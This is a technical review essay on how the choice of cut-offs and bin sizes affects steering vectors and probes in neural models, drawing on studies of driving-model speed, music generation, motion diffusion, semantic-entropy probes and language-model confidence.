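Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, show how much the choice of cases can affect the direction found. They computed vectors from wrong answers to correct ones on three sets of questions, about science, social bias and safety. One vector came from 80 questions on which the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, and the other from 80 on which it gave the wrong answer more. The labels meant the same thing in both groups, yet in two models the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.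 That comparison used a projection onto two dimensions, so the full vectors may differ less. Even so, the vectors seem to depend on which answer the model gave more probability at least as much as on which answer was correct. Yu and colleagues selected the cases directly, but moving a cut-off can change the mix of cases in a similar way.

### Small bins make directions unstable

Even on a straight path, two vectors will differ by chance. The error depends on how far apart the group means are compared with the spread within the groups. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

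SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the high group + total variance of the low group)

where the total variance adds up the variances of all the entries in an activation. If each group has n independent cases and the noise spreads over many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimated vector and the true one is roughly

1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.05, the cosine similarity between the direction found and the true direction would be 0.71 for 20 cases per group, 0.91 for 100 and 0.98 for 500. A cut-off that selects the top tenth of a 200-case data set leaves only 20 cases in that group.

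Noise makes a straight path look bent when vectors between neighbouring bins are compared. The low-to-middle vector adds the middle bin's mean and the middle-to-high vector subtracts it, so an error in that mean pushes the two vectors apart. With 200 cases per bin and an SNR of 0.05 between neighbours, they would typically be about 30° apart on a perfectly straight path, which is more than the 19° between the same vectors on the example curve. A researcher can avoid this artefact by computing the middle bin's mean from different cases for each vector.

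Tests on real activations show a similar dependence on sample size. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. In the longer thesis version, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, most of the 36 data sets needed about 100 pairs to reach a similarity of 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs, and 150 to reach 0.95. The smaller sets were subsets of the 500, which raises the similarities somewhat. The two activations in each pair also shared a question, so much of the variation between questions cancelled out. Studies that bin a continuous quantity usually have different inputs on either side of the cut-off, so they may need more examples.

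Using only extreme groups increases the distance between the means but leaves fewer cases. For a straight path and a normally distributed quantity, the trade-off is the same as for Gelman and Park's slopes, so the top and bottom 27% give the most precise direction. The top and bottom tenths leave too few cases, and give a direction about 3% less precise than a median split does.

### Using the means of many bins

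Two bins give only one difference between averages, which isn't enough to detect a bend in the path the averages follow as the quantity increases. Sliced inverse regression, which Li introduced in 1991, uses many bins. The researcher first rescales the inputs so that they have mean 0 and equal variance in every direction, then sorts the cases by the quantity, cuts them into slices and averages the inputs in each slice. A principal component analysis of these averages, weighted by slice size, finds the directions along which they vary most. Finally, the researcher converts those directions back to the original scale.

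The slices only trace the path, so their number has little effect on the direction found. Li simulated 100 cases in which an outcome depended on one direction among five inputs, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The correct weights were 0.5 for four inputs and 0 for the fifth. With 5, 10 or 20 slices, the average estimates were all within about 0.015 of these values. In large samples, the method still works even if each slice holds only two cases, because the errors average out.

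When the outcome depended on two directions among ten inputs, the second was harder to find. In one model with 400 cases, the squared correlation with the true directions was 0.91 to 0.93 for the first estimated direction and 0.75 to 0.80 for the second, depending on the number of slices. More noise lowered the second range to 0.49 to 0.55 but barely affected the first. For normally distributed inputs, Li also gives a statistical test of whether an extra direction is real.

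The method finds nothing if the outcome depends on a direction symmetrically, so that very low and very high values of w · h give the same result, because the slice averages then coincide. The rescaling step also requires more examples than dimensions, so a researcher with activations from 512 examples, each with 2,048 dimensions, would first have to reduce the number of dimensions or add a penalty.

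A principal component analysis can also make a bent path look straight. For the three bin means on the example curve, the first component explains 99.1% of the variance even without rescaling, although the two neighbouring vectors are 19° apart. For the whole curve, which turns by 63°, it explains 98.4%. A first component that explains most of the variance therefore doesn't guarantee that every cut-off gives nearly the same direction.

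### Do language models put ordered values on a line?

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, July 2026) cites earlier work in which models represented places and dates along straight directions, and a 2026 study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. The paper also reports tests of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on five ordered quantities: how deeply a bracket is nested (0 to 10), the indentation level of Python code (0 to 5), the row of a table cell, the column of a table cell, and the size of a number. Size was binned, with cut-offs at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

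For each quantity, Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations at every value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between these averages. The table also gives the best scores of linear probes on test data.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Probe score across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53 to 57% accuracy |
| Table column | 1 | 98 to 99.6% accuracy |
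| Indentation | 2 to 3 | 94 to 95% accuracy |
| Table row | 1 to 4 | 75 to 82% accuracy |
| Size of number | 4 to 5 | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 |

The results for Qwen3-4B are less clear than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the first component accounts for 98% of the variance for indentation and 95% for the size of numbers in at least one layer of that model. The number of components may therefore depend on the layer as much as on the quantity.

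A probe can score well even when a concept's levels don't lie along a straight line. For indentation, probes predicted the level with about 94% accuracy, but in the Gemma models one component explained only around half of the variance between levels. In such a model, a cut-off between levels 0 and 1 could give quite a different direction from one between levels 4 and 5.

Even with a single component, the direction found may depend on the cut-off. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 pointed in a clearly different direction, so the first component may mostly separate no nesting from some nesting. If so, any low group that included depth 0 would give roughly the same vector, but leaving depth 0 out could change the vector completely.

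Bassi and Tomar also tested whether the main components held the information that the probes used. They replaced the part of an activation along the top three components with the same part from a token with a different value. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, probe accuracy fell by 83 percentage points from 94%, and for indentation in Gemma-2-2B by 49 points from 93%. Replacing three random directions lowered accuracy by at most about one point on any of the four tasks scored by accuracy. Results for the size of numbers are harder to interpret, since the probe for Gemma-2-9B had an R² of −2.92 before any replacement. Because the test always replaced three components together, it does not show whether the values lie along a line or a curve within them. It also measured only the probes, so it does not show whether the models use these components when they write.

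### Does a wider gap give a better steering vector?

Researchers often keep only extreme cases, hoping for a cleaner steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results seem to support this. Across six models and 38 data sets on personality, truthfulness and safety, the SNR of the two groups correlated with steerability at 0.76. Steerability here is the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer over its opposite.

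Part of this correlation could come from vector length. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not rescale their vectors, so a vector twice as long moves activations twice as far at the same strength and can produce a steeper slope without pointing in a better direction. On the personality data, squared length alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. But length cannot explain all of it, because in the two Llama models squared length correlated with steerability at only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio correlated at 0.70 and 0.65.

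Braun and colleagues provide evidence that depends less on the steering vector's length. They counted how often steering moved the model away from the target answer, which happened for about a third of test questions overall and for 3 to 50% in individual data sets. These failures were less common when the groups were better separated. Lengthening a vector should not, by itself, reverse the direction in which it pushes the model.

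Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. Each of their two groups had 400 cases, and the groups differed on average only in the target property. Under these conditions, the formula for chance error above predicts such a relationship. The simulation supports using wider gaps to reduce noise, but it did not test curved paths or properties that vary along with the target.

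In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) report the conflicting result across 50 behaviours. They built each vector for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples and found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and how strongly the steered answers showed the trait. It is unclear what they measured as separation, because they describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores from a judge model. Their outcome measure could also hide a benefit of greater separation. As steering strength increased, the trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while the answers became less coherent. A longer vector reaches the point of decline at a lower strength, so it can do better or worse than a shorter one depending on the strength.

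These studies compare different behaviours, and a behaviour with a wide gap may be easier to steer for other reasons. To choose a cut-off, we need to know whether a wider gap helps for the same concept. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They sorted 300 questions from each of two data sets by the difference between the probabilities the model gave to the correct and wrong answers, and made a vector from each third. Larger differences were associated with longer vectors, more consistent directions and stronger steering. When they gave the vectors equal lengths, much of the difference in steering strength disappeared. The rest could reflect better directions, but Yu and colleagues give no figure for it.

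Yu and colleagues' probes suggest that a wider gap can also improve the direction, up to a point. They trained the probes to rank answers by the probability that the model gave them, using pairs of answers with small, medium or large differences in probability. They tested every probe on all pairs of answers to new science questions, so the wide-gap probes did not benefit from an easier test. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 70% with small differences to 78% with medium ones and 80% with large ones. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 66% with small differences to 84% with medium ones, and was about 83% with large ones.

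## How much do cut-offs matter for speed and other measured quantities?

Speed is well suited to testing cut-offs. Because a sensor measures it, researchers can relabel the same cases as often as they like without asking a judge for new ratings. In three studies of measured quantities, researchers changed their bins and reported the effects. In a driving model, one change of bins made a steering vector nearly useless. In a model that composes music and in models of human movement, the conclusions stayed the same when researchers changed the cut-offs. These results may not conflict, because the researchers changed quite different things in each study.

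### Steering a driving model by speed

The cut-offs of 25 and 50 km/h in the example of the ten road users come from *Words in Motion*, which Taş and Wagner first posted in June 2024 and last revised in May 2025. They studied models that predict six possible paths for a car, cyclist or pedestrian, based on the road user's recent movement, the map, the traffic lights and the surrounding traffic. Most of the steering results come from the RedMotion model and the Waymo Open Motion data set, which has 1.1 million examples of urban and suburban driving. In each example, the model receives about one second of past movement and predicts the next eight seconds.

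Taş and Wagner chose their cut-offs after looking at the distribution of speeds in the data. Besides low, moderate and high, they used a fourth class, "backwards", for negative speeds. They trained linear probes to predict the speed class while the model learned to forecast. The probes' errors had no influence on the model, so the probes could track how readable speed became without making it more readable. On Waymo, the probes were 94.5% accurate, while always guessing "low" would be right 62% of the time.

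Taş and Wagner built their steering vector by applying principal component analysis to the differences in activations between paired high-speed and low-speed cases. The cases in each pair also differ in ways other than speed, and the activation differences reflect those too. They then refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation using features, only some of which are active at once, and reconstructs the activation from them.

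Adding this vector at different strengths should change the forecast speed in proportion. Taş and Wagner plotted the percentage change in speed against the strength, for changes of up to 50% either way, and measured how straight the curve was. They used three measures: the correlation between strength and speed change, R², and a straightness index, which is the distance between the curve's two ends divided by its length. A perfectly straight response has a correlation and a straightness index of 1, but its R² can be lower if the vector has the wrong length.

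The refined vector had a correlation of 0.993 and an R² of 0.984, slightly better than the unrefined vector's 0.988 and 0.969. It could also adjust the forecast speed by degrees. When Taş and Wagner altered the test data so that all road users moved at about half their real future speed, the model's average error was large. Steering at a strength of −50, which should halve the forecast speed, reduced that error by nearly two thirds. Strengths of −30 and −70 reduced it less.

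### Three pairs of bins

Taş and Wagner then rebuilt the vector from each possible pair of their three forward speed bins.

| Groups compared | Correlation | R² | Straightness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 25 km/h) and high (above 50) | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Low (below 25) and moderate (25 to 50) | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Moderate (25 to 50) and high (above 50) | 0.355 | −0.734 | 0.533 |

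The third vector gives almost no control over speed. No other choice tested on Waymo lowered the correlation as much. The correlation stayed at or above 0.959 with activations from earlier in the model, and at or above 0.982 for every type and size of autoencoder.

The drop in correlation to 0.355 is better evidence that the third vector failed than the negative R² is. An R² from the best-fitting line would equal the squared correlation, 0.13, so a value of −0.734 means that the line was fixed in advance. It was apparently the line on which a strength of 50 makes the road user 50% faster. This R² is therefore lower when a vector has the wrong length, as well as when its effect is uneven. For this reason, another of their vectors, from a different kind of autoencoder, had an R² of −0.057 despite a correlation of 0.991. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the vector in this way.

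Taş and Wagner concluded that their method is more sensitive to the low cut-off than to the high one. In their reading, lowering the cut-off for "high" helped slightly, while raising the cut-off for "low" did serious harm.

However, all three pairs use the same cut-offs, 25 and 50 km/h, and differ only in which bins they compare. Raising the low cut-off to 50 would normally mean comparing everything below 50 with everything above it, so the low group would still contain all the slow cases. The third pair leaves out the slow cases, which removes most of the data set. The three pairs also don't show what would happen with other cut-offs, such as 20 and 45 or 30 and 60. The table does show that, in this model and with this method, a usable vector needed the cases below 25 km/h.

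### Why the third vector may have failed

Taş and Wagner do not test the causes, so the explanations below are inferences from their figures and their method.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because both groups had plenty of cases unless the vectors came from a small subset. On Waymo, 62% of the 1.1 million examples are low-speed and 4% are moving backwards, which leaves 34%, or more than 350,000, for the moderate and high bins together.

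The mix of road users is a better candidate. Practically all pedestrians fall into the low bin. The average cyclist's speed is at the lower cut-off, and few cyclists exceed 50 km/h. Any comparison with the low bin therefore partly compares pedestrians with vehicles, while comparing the moderate and high bins mostly compares vehicles with vehicles. Probes for the type of road user were also highly accurate throughout the encoder, so the activations separate the types clearly. The unrefined speed vector is only 10.9° from a vector that Taş and Wagner built to turn pedestrians into vehicles, whereas unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to 90° apart.

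Taş and Wagner expected this small angle because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. Their acceleration vector supports this explanation. They built it from accelerating and decelerating cases, which do not set pedestrians against vehicles by design, yet it lies just 6.8° from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. The speed, acceleration and pedestrian-to-vehicle vectors may therefore all follow a general direction for faster motion rather than one for type. Rebuilding the speed vectors from vehicles alone would help settle this. If low against moderate still worked and moderate against high still failed, type could not be the main cause.

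Whether an agent is stationary may matter as much as its type. In the final version of the paper, 28% of Waymo cases are classed as stationary. If these are all in the low-speed bin, they make up 45% of it, and the two successful vectors partly capture the difference between stationary and moving agents. Bassi and Tomar found a similar pattern for bracket depth, where depth zero differed from the other depths.

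Principal component analysis could turn a moderate weakness into a complete failure. For a pair of cases with a difference d between their activations, and a direction b of length 1, the first component is the b that maximises the average of (b · d)², which is

(b · μ)² + variance of (b · d)

where μ is the mean difference. (Some implementations subtract μ first, which leaves only the second term.) Speed therefore competes with every other property that varies between the two cases. If turning, for example, produces larger squared differences than speed does, the first component follows turning.

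The ten road users show how this can happen. Suppose one entry of the activation is the natural logarithm of speed. The average squared difference in that entry is 2.13 over all pairs of a low and a moderate case, but only 0.35 over pairs of a moderate and a high case, because going from 35 to 60 km/h is a smaller step on a logarithmic scale than going from 12 to 35. If a second, unrelated entry always has an average squared difference of 1, the first component follows speed for low against moderate and the unrelated property for moderate against high. The switch is abrupt and happens as soon as the unrelated property has the larger average squared difference. A difference in means would still point along speed in both cases, apart from chance error, because the unrelated property averages out.

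If the entry were speed itself, the average squared difference would be 634 between low and moderate speeds and 720 between moderate and high speeds, so the third vector should have worked about as well as the second. The explanation therefore holds only if activations change less with each extra km/h at higher speeds, which seems plausible but is untested here.

The test cases could also have contributed. If Taş and Wagner measured the response over the usual mix of Waymo cases, they mostly applied the third vector to road users slower than any used to build it. If speed follows a curved path like the one described in the last section, a direction from the upper part of the range would fit slow cases badly even if it suited fast ones. Reporting the response separately for slow and fast road users would show whether the vector fails everywhere or only outside the speeds used to build it.

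### The same cut-offs on different roads

Taş and Wagner also trained RedMotion on Argoverse 2, a second set of driving recordings, from six cities. They kept the cut-offs and the lengths of past and future movement the same. This table compares the unrefined vectors.

| | Waymo | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the speed probe | 94.5% | 75.3% |
| Correlation between strength and speed change | 0.988 | 0.877 |
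| R² | 0.969 | 0.275 |
| Share of cases that are low-speed | 62% | 53% |
| Share moving backwards | 4% | 24% |

They think this supports the idea that steering works better where a probe can separate the classes. The results are consistent with that, but there are only two data sets, and their labels mean different things.

A cut-off of 25 km/h lies at about the 66th percentile of speed on Waymo and the 77th on Argoverse 2, counting backward movement as slower than low. The moderate and high bins together hold 34% of cases in one and 23% in the other. The guessing rates differ too, although this doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. The Waymo probe avoids 86% of the errors that always guessing "low" would make, and the Argoverse 2 probe avoids 47%. (These figures assume that shortening the Argoverse 2 recordings left the shares unchanged.)

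The "backwards" class adds a third cut-off, at 0 km/h, which may be the most troublesome. It is unlikely that a quarter of road users in six cities were reversing. Taş and Wagner count 51% of Argoverse 2 cases as stationary, and a small measurement error can give a parked car a slightly negative speed. If most "backwards" cases arise this way, whether a parked car is labelled "low" or "backwards" depends on noise, and a probe has little to learn from the distinction. Merging the two classes would show how much of the accuracy gap remains.

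On Argoverse 2, Taş and Wagner built the steering vector from low- and moderate-speed cases because low and high speeds "did not yield good results", which they suspected was due to the different distribution of speeds. This vector could speed up the forecasts but could not slow them by more than 3%.

This qualifies their conclusion about the high cut-off. Comparing low cases with moderate rather than high ones made almost no difference on Waymo, but on Argoverse 2 one comparison gave a partly usable vector and the other gave a vector they discarded. The results of testing cut-offs on one data set may therefore not hold on another, even with the same model design, quantity and cut-offs.

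More recent research on driving has also treated speed as continuous. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) used regression probes on three vision-language models, which take in video and answer in text. The probes' estimates of the current speed were much more precise than the ones the models wrote. Predicting speed directly requires no cut-offs, though the distribution of speeds in the data can still affect the result.

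### Extreme groups in music

*Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) reached a more reassuring result with the Multitrack Music Transformer, a model that writes orchestral music as a series of notes. The study used steering to try to control the average pitch and average length of the notes. For each property, it computed the difference in means between 1,280 pieces from the bottom fifth of a music collection and 1,280 from the top fifth. The cut-offs were 60 semitones (middle C) and 67.6 for pitch, and 6.5 and 14.5 ticks, the model's unit of time, for duration.

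Prokopiou and colleagues report that these cut-offs were stable under other choices of extreme quantiles. They give no figures, do not name the other quantiles and add no further detail, so "stable" could refer to the direction of the vectors, their effect on the music or both.

Even with figures, the test would be lenient, because groups placed symmetrically around the middle of the range can give the same direction even when the path is curved. It would be much stronger evidence if the fourth and fifth quintiles of pitch gave the same direction as the first and second.

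A stable vector can still mix two properties, and these vectors overlap a good deal. In this model's ordinary activations, the absolute cosine similarity between the pitch and duration vectors averages 0.49 over the layers and reaches 0.81.

The length of the vector matters here too. For a normally distributed property on a straight path, comparing the top and bottom tenths gives a vector 25% longer than comparing the top and bottom fifths. With the simplest controller that Prokopiou and colleagues tried, a strength of 1 produced an average pitch of 82 semitones, but a strength of 2 produced only 78. Changing the quantiles could therefore alter the music even if the vector's direction stayed the same, unless the researcher rescaled the vector.

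Their main method may be more sensitive to the cut-offs than a plain difference in means. It converts activations into sparse autoencoder features, keeps those active in at least 8% of a group's cases, and deletes any feature active in both groups. Groups nearer the middle of the range would probably share more features, so the method would delete more. A small shift in a quantile could therefore remove a feature entirely, while in a difference in means it would only change that feature's weight.

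Percentiles taken from a collection also may not match what the model writes. In the test of raising pitch, unsteered pieces already averaged 68.8 semitones, above the cut-off for "high". Steering with a fixed strength raised the average by 3.5 semitones, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 23. Pitch may have had more room to fall than to rise, or the model may be hard to steer towards very high notes. In either case, the model's normal output did not fall between the groups that defined "low" and "high". Prokopiou and colleagues used one model and one collection, so it is unclear whether the stability they report would hold for others.

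### Floating bodies and cut-offs in a gap

The most detailed test is in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026), which studied models that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into six seconds of human animation. These diffusion models begin with random noise and remove it step by step, and at every step they also estimate the finished motion. Ghorbani tested whether the activations contain information about the physics of the final motion that a probe cannot get from that estimate. For balance and for whether a body is in flight, the activations added almost nothing.

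The labels come from joint positions and several cut-offs. A foot counts as touching the ground if its ankle is below 12 cm or its toe is below 6 cm, and that joint is nearly still. A body counts as airborne if every foot joint is above its contact height and no knee, wrist or pelvis is within 15 cm of the floor. An airborne body counts as "floating" if it accelerates downwards at less than 2 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² in free fall.

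Ghorbani changed these values one at a time and recomputed the labels for two versions of a model called MDM, one that removes noise in 50 steps and one that uses 1,000. The table shows the share of frames in which the body floats, as a range over three runs.

| Setting | 50-step version | 1,000-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Original cut-offs | 3.8 to 4.7% | 8.6 to 9.7% |
| Contact heights 25% lower | 6.4 to 7.6% | 13.1 to 13.8% |
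| Contact heights 25% higher | 2.8 to 3.6% | 6.1 to 6.6% |
| Distance for knees, wrists and pelvis 10 cm | 3.8 to 4.7% | 8.7 to 9.7% |
| Distance for knees, wrists and pelvis 20 cm | 3.8 to 4.7% | 8.6 to 9.6% |
| Floating below 1 m/s² | 3.7 to 4.6% | 8.5 to 9.5% |
| Floating below 3 m/s² | 3.9 to 4.7% | 8.7 to 9.8% |

The choice of contact heights changes the measured amount of floating by a factor of about two, but at every setting the 1,000-step version floats about twice as often as the 50-step one. The comparison between the models depends much less on the contact heights than either model's own figure does, because changing them affects both models similarly.

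Tripling the cut-off for floating from 1 to 3 m/s² has almost no effect, probably because the cut-off lies in a gap between two clusters, so moving it relabels very few cases. In an earlier count by Ghorbani of 418 airborne stretches in one run, 209 had a downward acceleration above 5 m/s², 195 were within 2 m/s² of zero, and only 14 were anywhere else. The cut-off of 25 km/h in the driving study has no such gap around it, at least for cyclists, whose average speed is almost exactly 25 km/h. Researchers can easily count the cases near a cut-off before training any probe, which gives a first indication of how much the exact value matters.

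A label's definition can be wrong even when its cut-off does no harm. The 195 stretches with almost no downward acceleration came from an earlier rule that looked only at the feet. When Ghorbani inspected them, 48 were bodies resting on a hand or knee, as in crawling or a cartwheel, and another 48 had raised but nearly motionless feet, as on a balance beam. With that rule, the median downward acceleration during jumps appeared to be 3.75 and 7.55 m/s² in two runs of the 1,000-step version. Once Ghorbani separated floating bodies from falling ones, the median was above 9 m/s² in every run. No cut-off on foot height could have fixed the old rule, because the label needed information about other parts of the body. Requiring the feet to rise above 15 cm, for example, would have kept 44% of the false jumps and lost 27% of the real ones.

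Ghorbani also repeated part of the probing analysis with the changed cut-offs, using one run of each version. For balance, adding the activations to the estimate changed R² by between −0.018 and +0.004, so the conclusion held. For the fitted downward acceleration of airborne bodies, adding the activations still raised R² by 0.023 to 0.102.

This is weaker evidence about binning than it may seem, because balance and downward acceleration are both continuous targets. The contact heights affect how these targets are computed and which frames count, but they don't divide either one into "high" and "low". The cut-off for floating isn't used in either target, so changing it left the probe scores exactly the same. Ghorbani doesn't report rerunning the probes with different cut-offs for the yes-or-no labels, which are whether a body is in flight and whether an airborne body floats or falls.

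The study's one clear exception to its main finding also depends on the cut-off for floating. Early in the process, MDM's activations improved predictions of how fast a body would fall during a jump, adding about 0.08 to R². That analysis excludes everything below 2 m/s², which doesn't count as falling. Few stretches lie near that value, but those that do are more than three standard deviations below the typical fall rate. Since R² depends on squared errors, including or excluding a few of them could change it noticeably. Testing this would be quick, because Ghorbani's probes run on saved activations in an hour or less on a laptop.

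## How much do cut-offs matter for uncertainty, confidence and stakes?

Researchers can't directly measure how uncertain a language model is or how much is at stake in a conversation, so they estimate both. For uncertainty, they compare the model's answers with each other, read its output probabilities, or ask it how confident it is. For stakes, they may ask another model for a rating. A case near a cut-off can therefore change sides if the researcher moves the cut-off or if a second measurement gives a different value.

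### Semantic entropy from ten answers

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues compared several ways of turning semantic entropy into labels. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers to the same question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers went into the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the ten answers in group k. If all ten answers name Paris, H is 0. If nine name Paris and one names Rome, H is 0.33, and an even split between the two gives 0.69. Ten different answers give the maximum, 2.30. High entropy is a warning that the model may be making its answer up, but sampling ten answers to every question is expensive. The probe estimates the entropy from the activations for a single answer.

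With ten answers, H can take at most 42 values, because there are only 42 possible combinations of group sizes. No value lies between 0 and 0.33, so every cut-off in that gap produces the same labels. The labels also vary with random sampling. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Ten samples will all agree in 35% of runs (H = 0), split nine to one in 39% (H = 0.33) and split more evenly in the other 26% (H of at least 0.50). With a cut-off between 0 and 0.50, this question would be labelled "high" in some runs and "low" in others.

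Kossen and colleagues used the cut-off that minimises squared distances within the two groups. Besides their practical reasons for using two labels, they argued that binning loses little because a logistic probe still outputs a graded probability. This is reasonable if activations follow a straight path as entropy rises. If the path bends, the probability may rank cases poorly within the "high" or "low" group, because the labels don't distinguish those cases.

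One of their experiments gives the argument some support. They gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. However, the two conditions differ widely in entropy, so the experiment does not show whether the probability tracks smaller differences.

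### Three checks on the labels

Kossen and colleagues first tried a cut-off that put equal numbers of cases in each group. Their own rule did slightly better, and they concluded that the probes did not seem overly sensitive to the choice. They ran this check on one model, Llama-2-70B, with sentence-length answers and with training and test questions from the same datasets. How much the check shows depends on how far apart the two cut-offs were and on whether the test labels changed with the cut-off. If the labels did change, even identical probes could have scored slightly differently.

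The second check replaced the 0 and 1 labels with soft labels, which were numbers from a sigmoid curve centred on the cut-off. A case just above the cut-off might get 0.55 and a case far above it 0.99. Early results showed no improvement. Soft labels should reduce the harm from noise near the cut-off, but they still require a cut-off. A probe that predicts the entropy value directly would have been a better test of whether the cut-off was needed, but Kossen and colleagues do not report one.

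For sentence-length answers, they also tried dropping training cases between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, about 250 of the 1,000 cases. This helped slightly with Llama-2-70B but was unnecessary with Llama-3-70B. They removed these cases only from the training data, so the gain did not come from an easier test. The same filter did not help probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct. GPT-4 had judged the correctness of these longer answers with a yes or no, so dropping these cases would not have removed doubtful correctness labels. This fits the idea that the filter helps by removing unreliable entropy labels, although the effect was small and appeared in only one model.

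### The entropy scores also rest on a cut-off

Kossen and colleagues tested their entropy probes on high and low labels, not on the entropy values. AUROC in the later layers ranged from 0.7 to 0.95. If entropy were normally distributed and the cut-off were at the median, these scores would correspond to correlations of 0.44 to 0.92 between the probe's output and entropy. Real entropy values are neither normally distributed nor continuous, so the conversion is rough.

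Kossen and colleagues found that probes predicted entropy labels with a higher AUROC than they predicted correctness, and inferred that activations capture entropy better. But AUROC depends on the cut-off used to create the labels, so a different entropy cut-off could have widened or narrowed the gap.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probes for Llama-2-7B scored very highly even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ was the only one of their four datasets with many yes-no questions. If a model's answers can only mean "yes" or "no", their entropy cannot exceed 0.69. A cut-off above that value would put every such question in the "low" group, so a probe could score well just by recognising yes-no questions. A cut-off below 0.69 would put some of them in the "high" group and make this shortcut less useful.

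Their main practical result depends less on the cut-off. When they tested whether the probes could detect wrong answers, the test labels marked whether each answer was correct, so the entropy cut-off could affect only training. On datasets outside the training data, entropy probes beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) in six comparisons. On familiar datasets, the two performed about equally well.

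### Four later studies of confidence

Four papers from 2026 studied how models represent their own confidence, and they built their groups in different ways. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared the 25 most confident answers with the 25 least confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) ranked questions by the margin between answering and abstaining. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used the top and bottom 100. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) trained regression probes but used two groups for steering.

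| Study | Model | Groups or target | Main result | Other groups or cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues on stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B | 25 most and 25 least confident answers | Steering right after the answer changes stated confidence; restoring the activation there recovers 24% of lost confidence | Other experiments used the top and bottom three of ten classes |
| Kumaran and colleagues on abstention | Gemma 3 27B | 25 questions with wide margins and 25 with narrow ones | Steering moves abstention between 66.5% and 7.0% | The methods section describes one selection |
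| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B | Top and bottom 100 for steering; yes-or-no labels for probes | AUROC of 0.94 for later abstention and 0.66 for correctness | The methods section describes one group size |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Regression on correctness or binned accuracy | R² of up to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence | Two descriptions of the steering groups, with no comparison |

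None of these results shows directly how much a steering vector changes when the same model's groups change. The designs still give some clues.

### Twenty-five answers from each end

In the study of stated confidence, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and rated each answer on a ten-class scale from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Kumaran and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from 25 answers at each end of a pool of 3,000. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

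Adding the vector at the newline right after an answer raised or lowered the confidence the model then stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it one token later had no such effect. At the newline, the model has not yet reached the request for a rating, so the result suggests that it computes its confidence without being asked.

The label "the 25 most confident" makes the high group sound more precisely selected than it is, because Gemma favoured the higher classes and answers in the same class tie. Taking 100 answers instead of 25 might therefore leave the upper cut-off unchanged while adding less extreme cases to the low group.

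Kumaran and colleagues do not report steering vectors from other group sizes, but several of their other experiments defined high and low as the top three and bottom three classes. In one, they took answers from the top three classes, erased the information about each answer and then restored a single activation. Restoring the activation at the newline recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none. The wider groups thus point to the same location as the extreme ones, but they do not show that the direction there stays the same.

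Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B with much milder groups. Because of how Qwen's ratings were distributed, they compared "Likely" (60 to 70%) with "Unlikely" (30 to 40%), and steering had a weaker effect. The direction may have been noisier, because the gap between the groups' ratings was a third of Gemma's. On a straight path, that would divide the signal-to-noise ratio by nine. If that ratio were 0.5 with the wide gap, the expected cosine similarity to the true direction, with 25 cases per group, would fall from 0.96 to 0.76. The vector's length probably doesn't explain the weaker effect, since they followed the same procedure as for Gemma, which rescales every vector to 3% of the typical activation's length. But Qwen is also a different and smaller model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the narrower gap from that of the change in model.

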